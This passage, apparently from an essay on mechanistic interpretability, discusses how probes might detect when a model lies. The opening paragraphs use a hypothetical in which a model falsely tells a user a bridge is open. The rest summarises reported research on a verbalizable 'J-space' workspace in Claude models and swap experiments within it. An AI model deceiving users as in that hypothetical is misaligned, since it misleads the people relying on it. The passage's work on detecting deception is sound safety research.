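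This translation is not enough, because the researchers probably worked it out from honest answers. When B is honest, what it believes and what it is about to say are the same, so the two units might encode either. If they encode what B is about to say, then when B falsely tells a user that the bridge is open, its activations will be (1, 3) and the detector will not flag the statement. The researchers therefore need cases in which belief and assertion differ, which they could create by giving B clear evidence that the bridge is closed and instructing it to deny this. They should also intervene on the state they are reading to check that it still guides B's route planning while B denies the closure.

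Even a correct reading would not establish that B lied, since an actor on stage also says things he believes are false. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question whether today's most advanced models have the states that lying requires, and how to identify them. On most accounts, those states include an intention to deceive, so a full lie detector would have to read goals as well as beliefs.

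There is little evidence so far that such detectors transfer. The probe that Usama and Chang moved between models barely beat guessing, and it predicted whether an answer would be correct, not whether the model believed it.

### A workspace identified by what its states do

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that some of a language model's states have a much wider role than others. They took inspiration from global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many specialized processes can read.

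The researchers first looked for states that dispose a model to say a particular word. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state h changes the final layer at the same and later positions in the text, then averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Changing the hidden state along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of states that consist of a few such directions. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

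The researchers found these states by their connection with speech, but the states also affected silent reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

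Another experiment shows why finding information is not enough. The model read a passage in Spanish and did one of four tasks, while the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions at the question's words.

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | still in Spanish |
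| Say whether the passage changes language | no change |

"Spanish" was present in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, but it affected the answer only in the first two. However, the swap left the words of the passage alone, so the model could still have drawn on them to continue in Spanish. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. To continue a text with lines of equal length, the model has to keep track of how long each line is, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the model had to state the length, numbers appeared there, and changing them at every position changed the answer from 46 to 65.

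After the swap, the model reports and reasons as if the passage were in French, but writes as if it were in Spanish. A functionalist can say that two states now split the role that one belief normally plays. The state in the J-space plays more of that role because it affects many tasks, while the other works more like a skill. Two models might therefore share the state that governs their reports but differ in the one that governs how they write, and a test that used only questions and answers would miss the difference.

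The finding also counts against relying on overall geometry. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into two parts, and the part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other part did so in only 5%. A score such as CKA, which mainly reflects the largest variations, could therefore miss most of what determines a model's reports.

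The method finds concepts that have one-word names, but it doesn't yet identify beliefs. For example, it can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results in three Claude models of different sizes, but all three come from one company, and the swaps took place within a single model. The results suggest that the three models are organized similarly, but not that any two share a particular belief.

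Gurnee and colleagues' claim about the workspace concerns access, meaning which information a model can report and reason with. They take no position on whether the workspace is related to subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work, comment on it. They mention that the researchers were still revising their report, partly in response to questions the two had asked.

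When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions, the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, and so did its description of how a person feels on opening a letter from someone she has not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, which would be true whether or not the model has experiences of its own.
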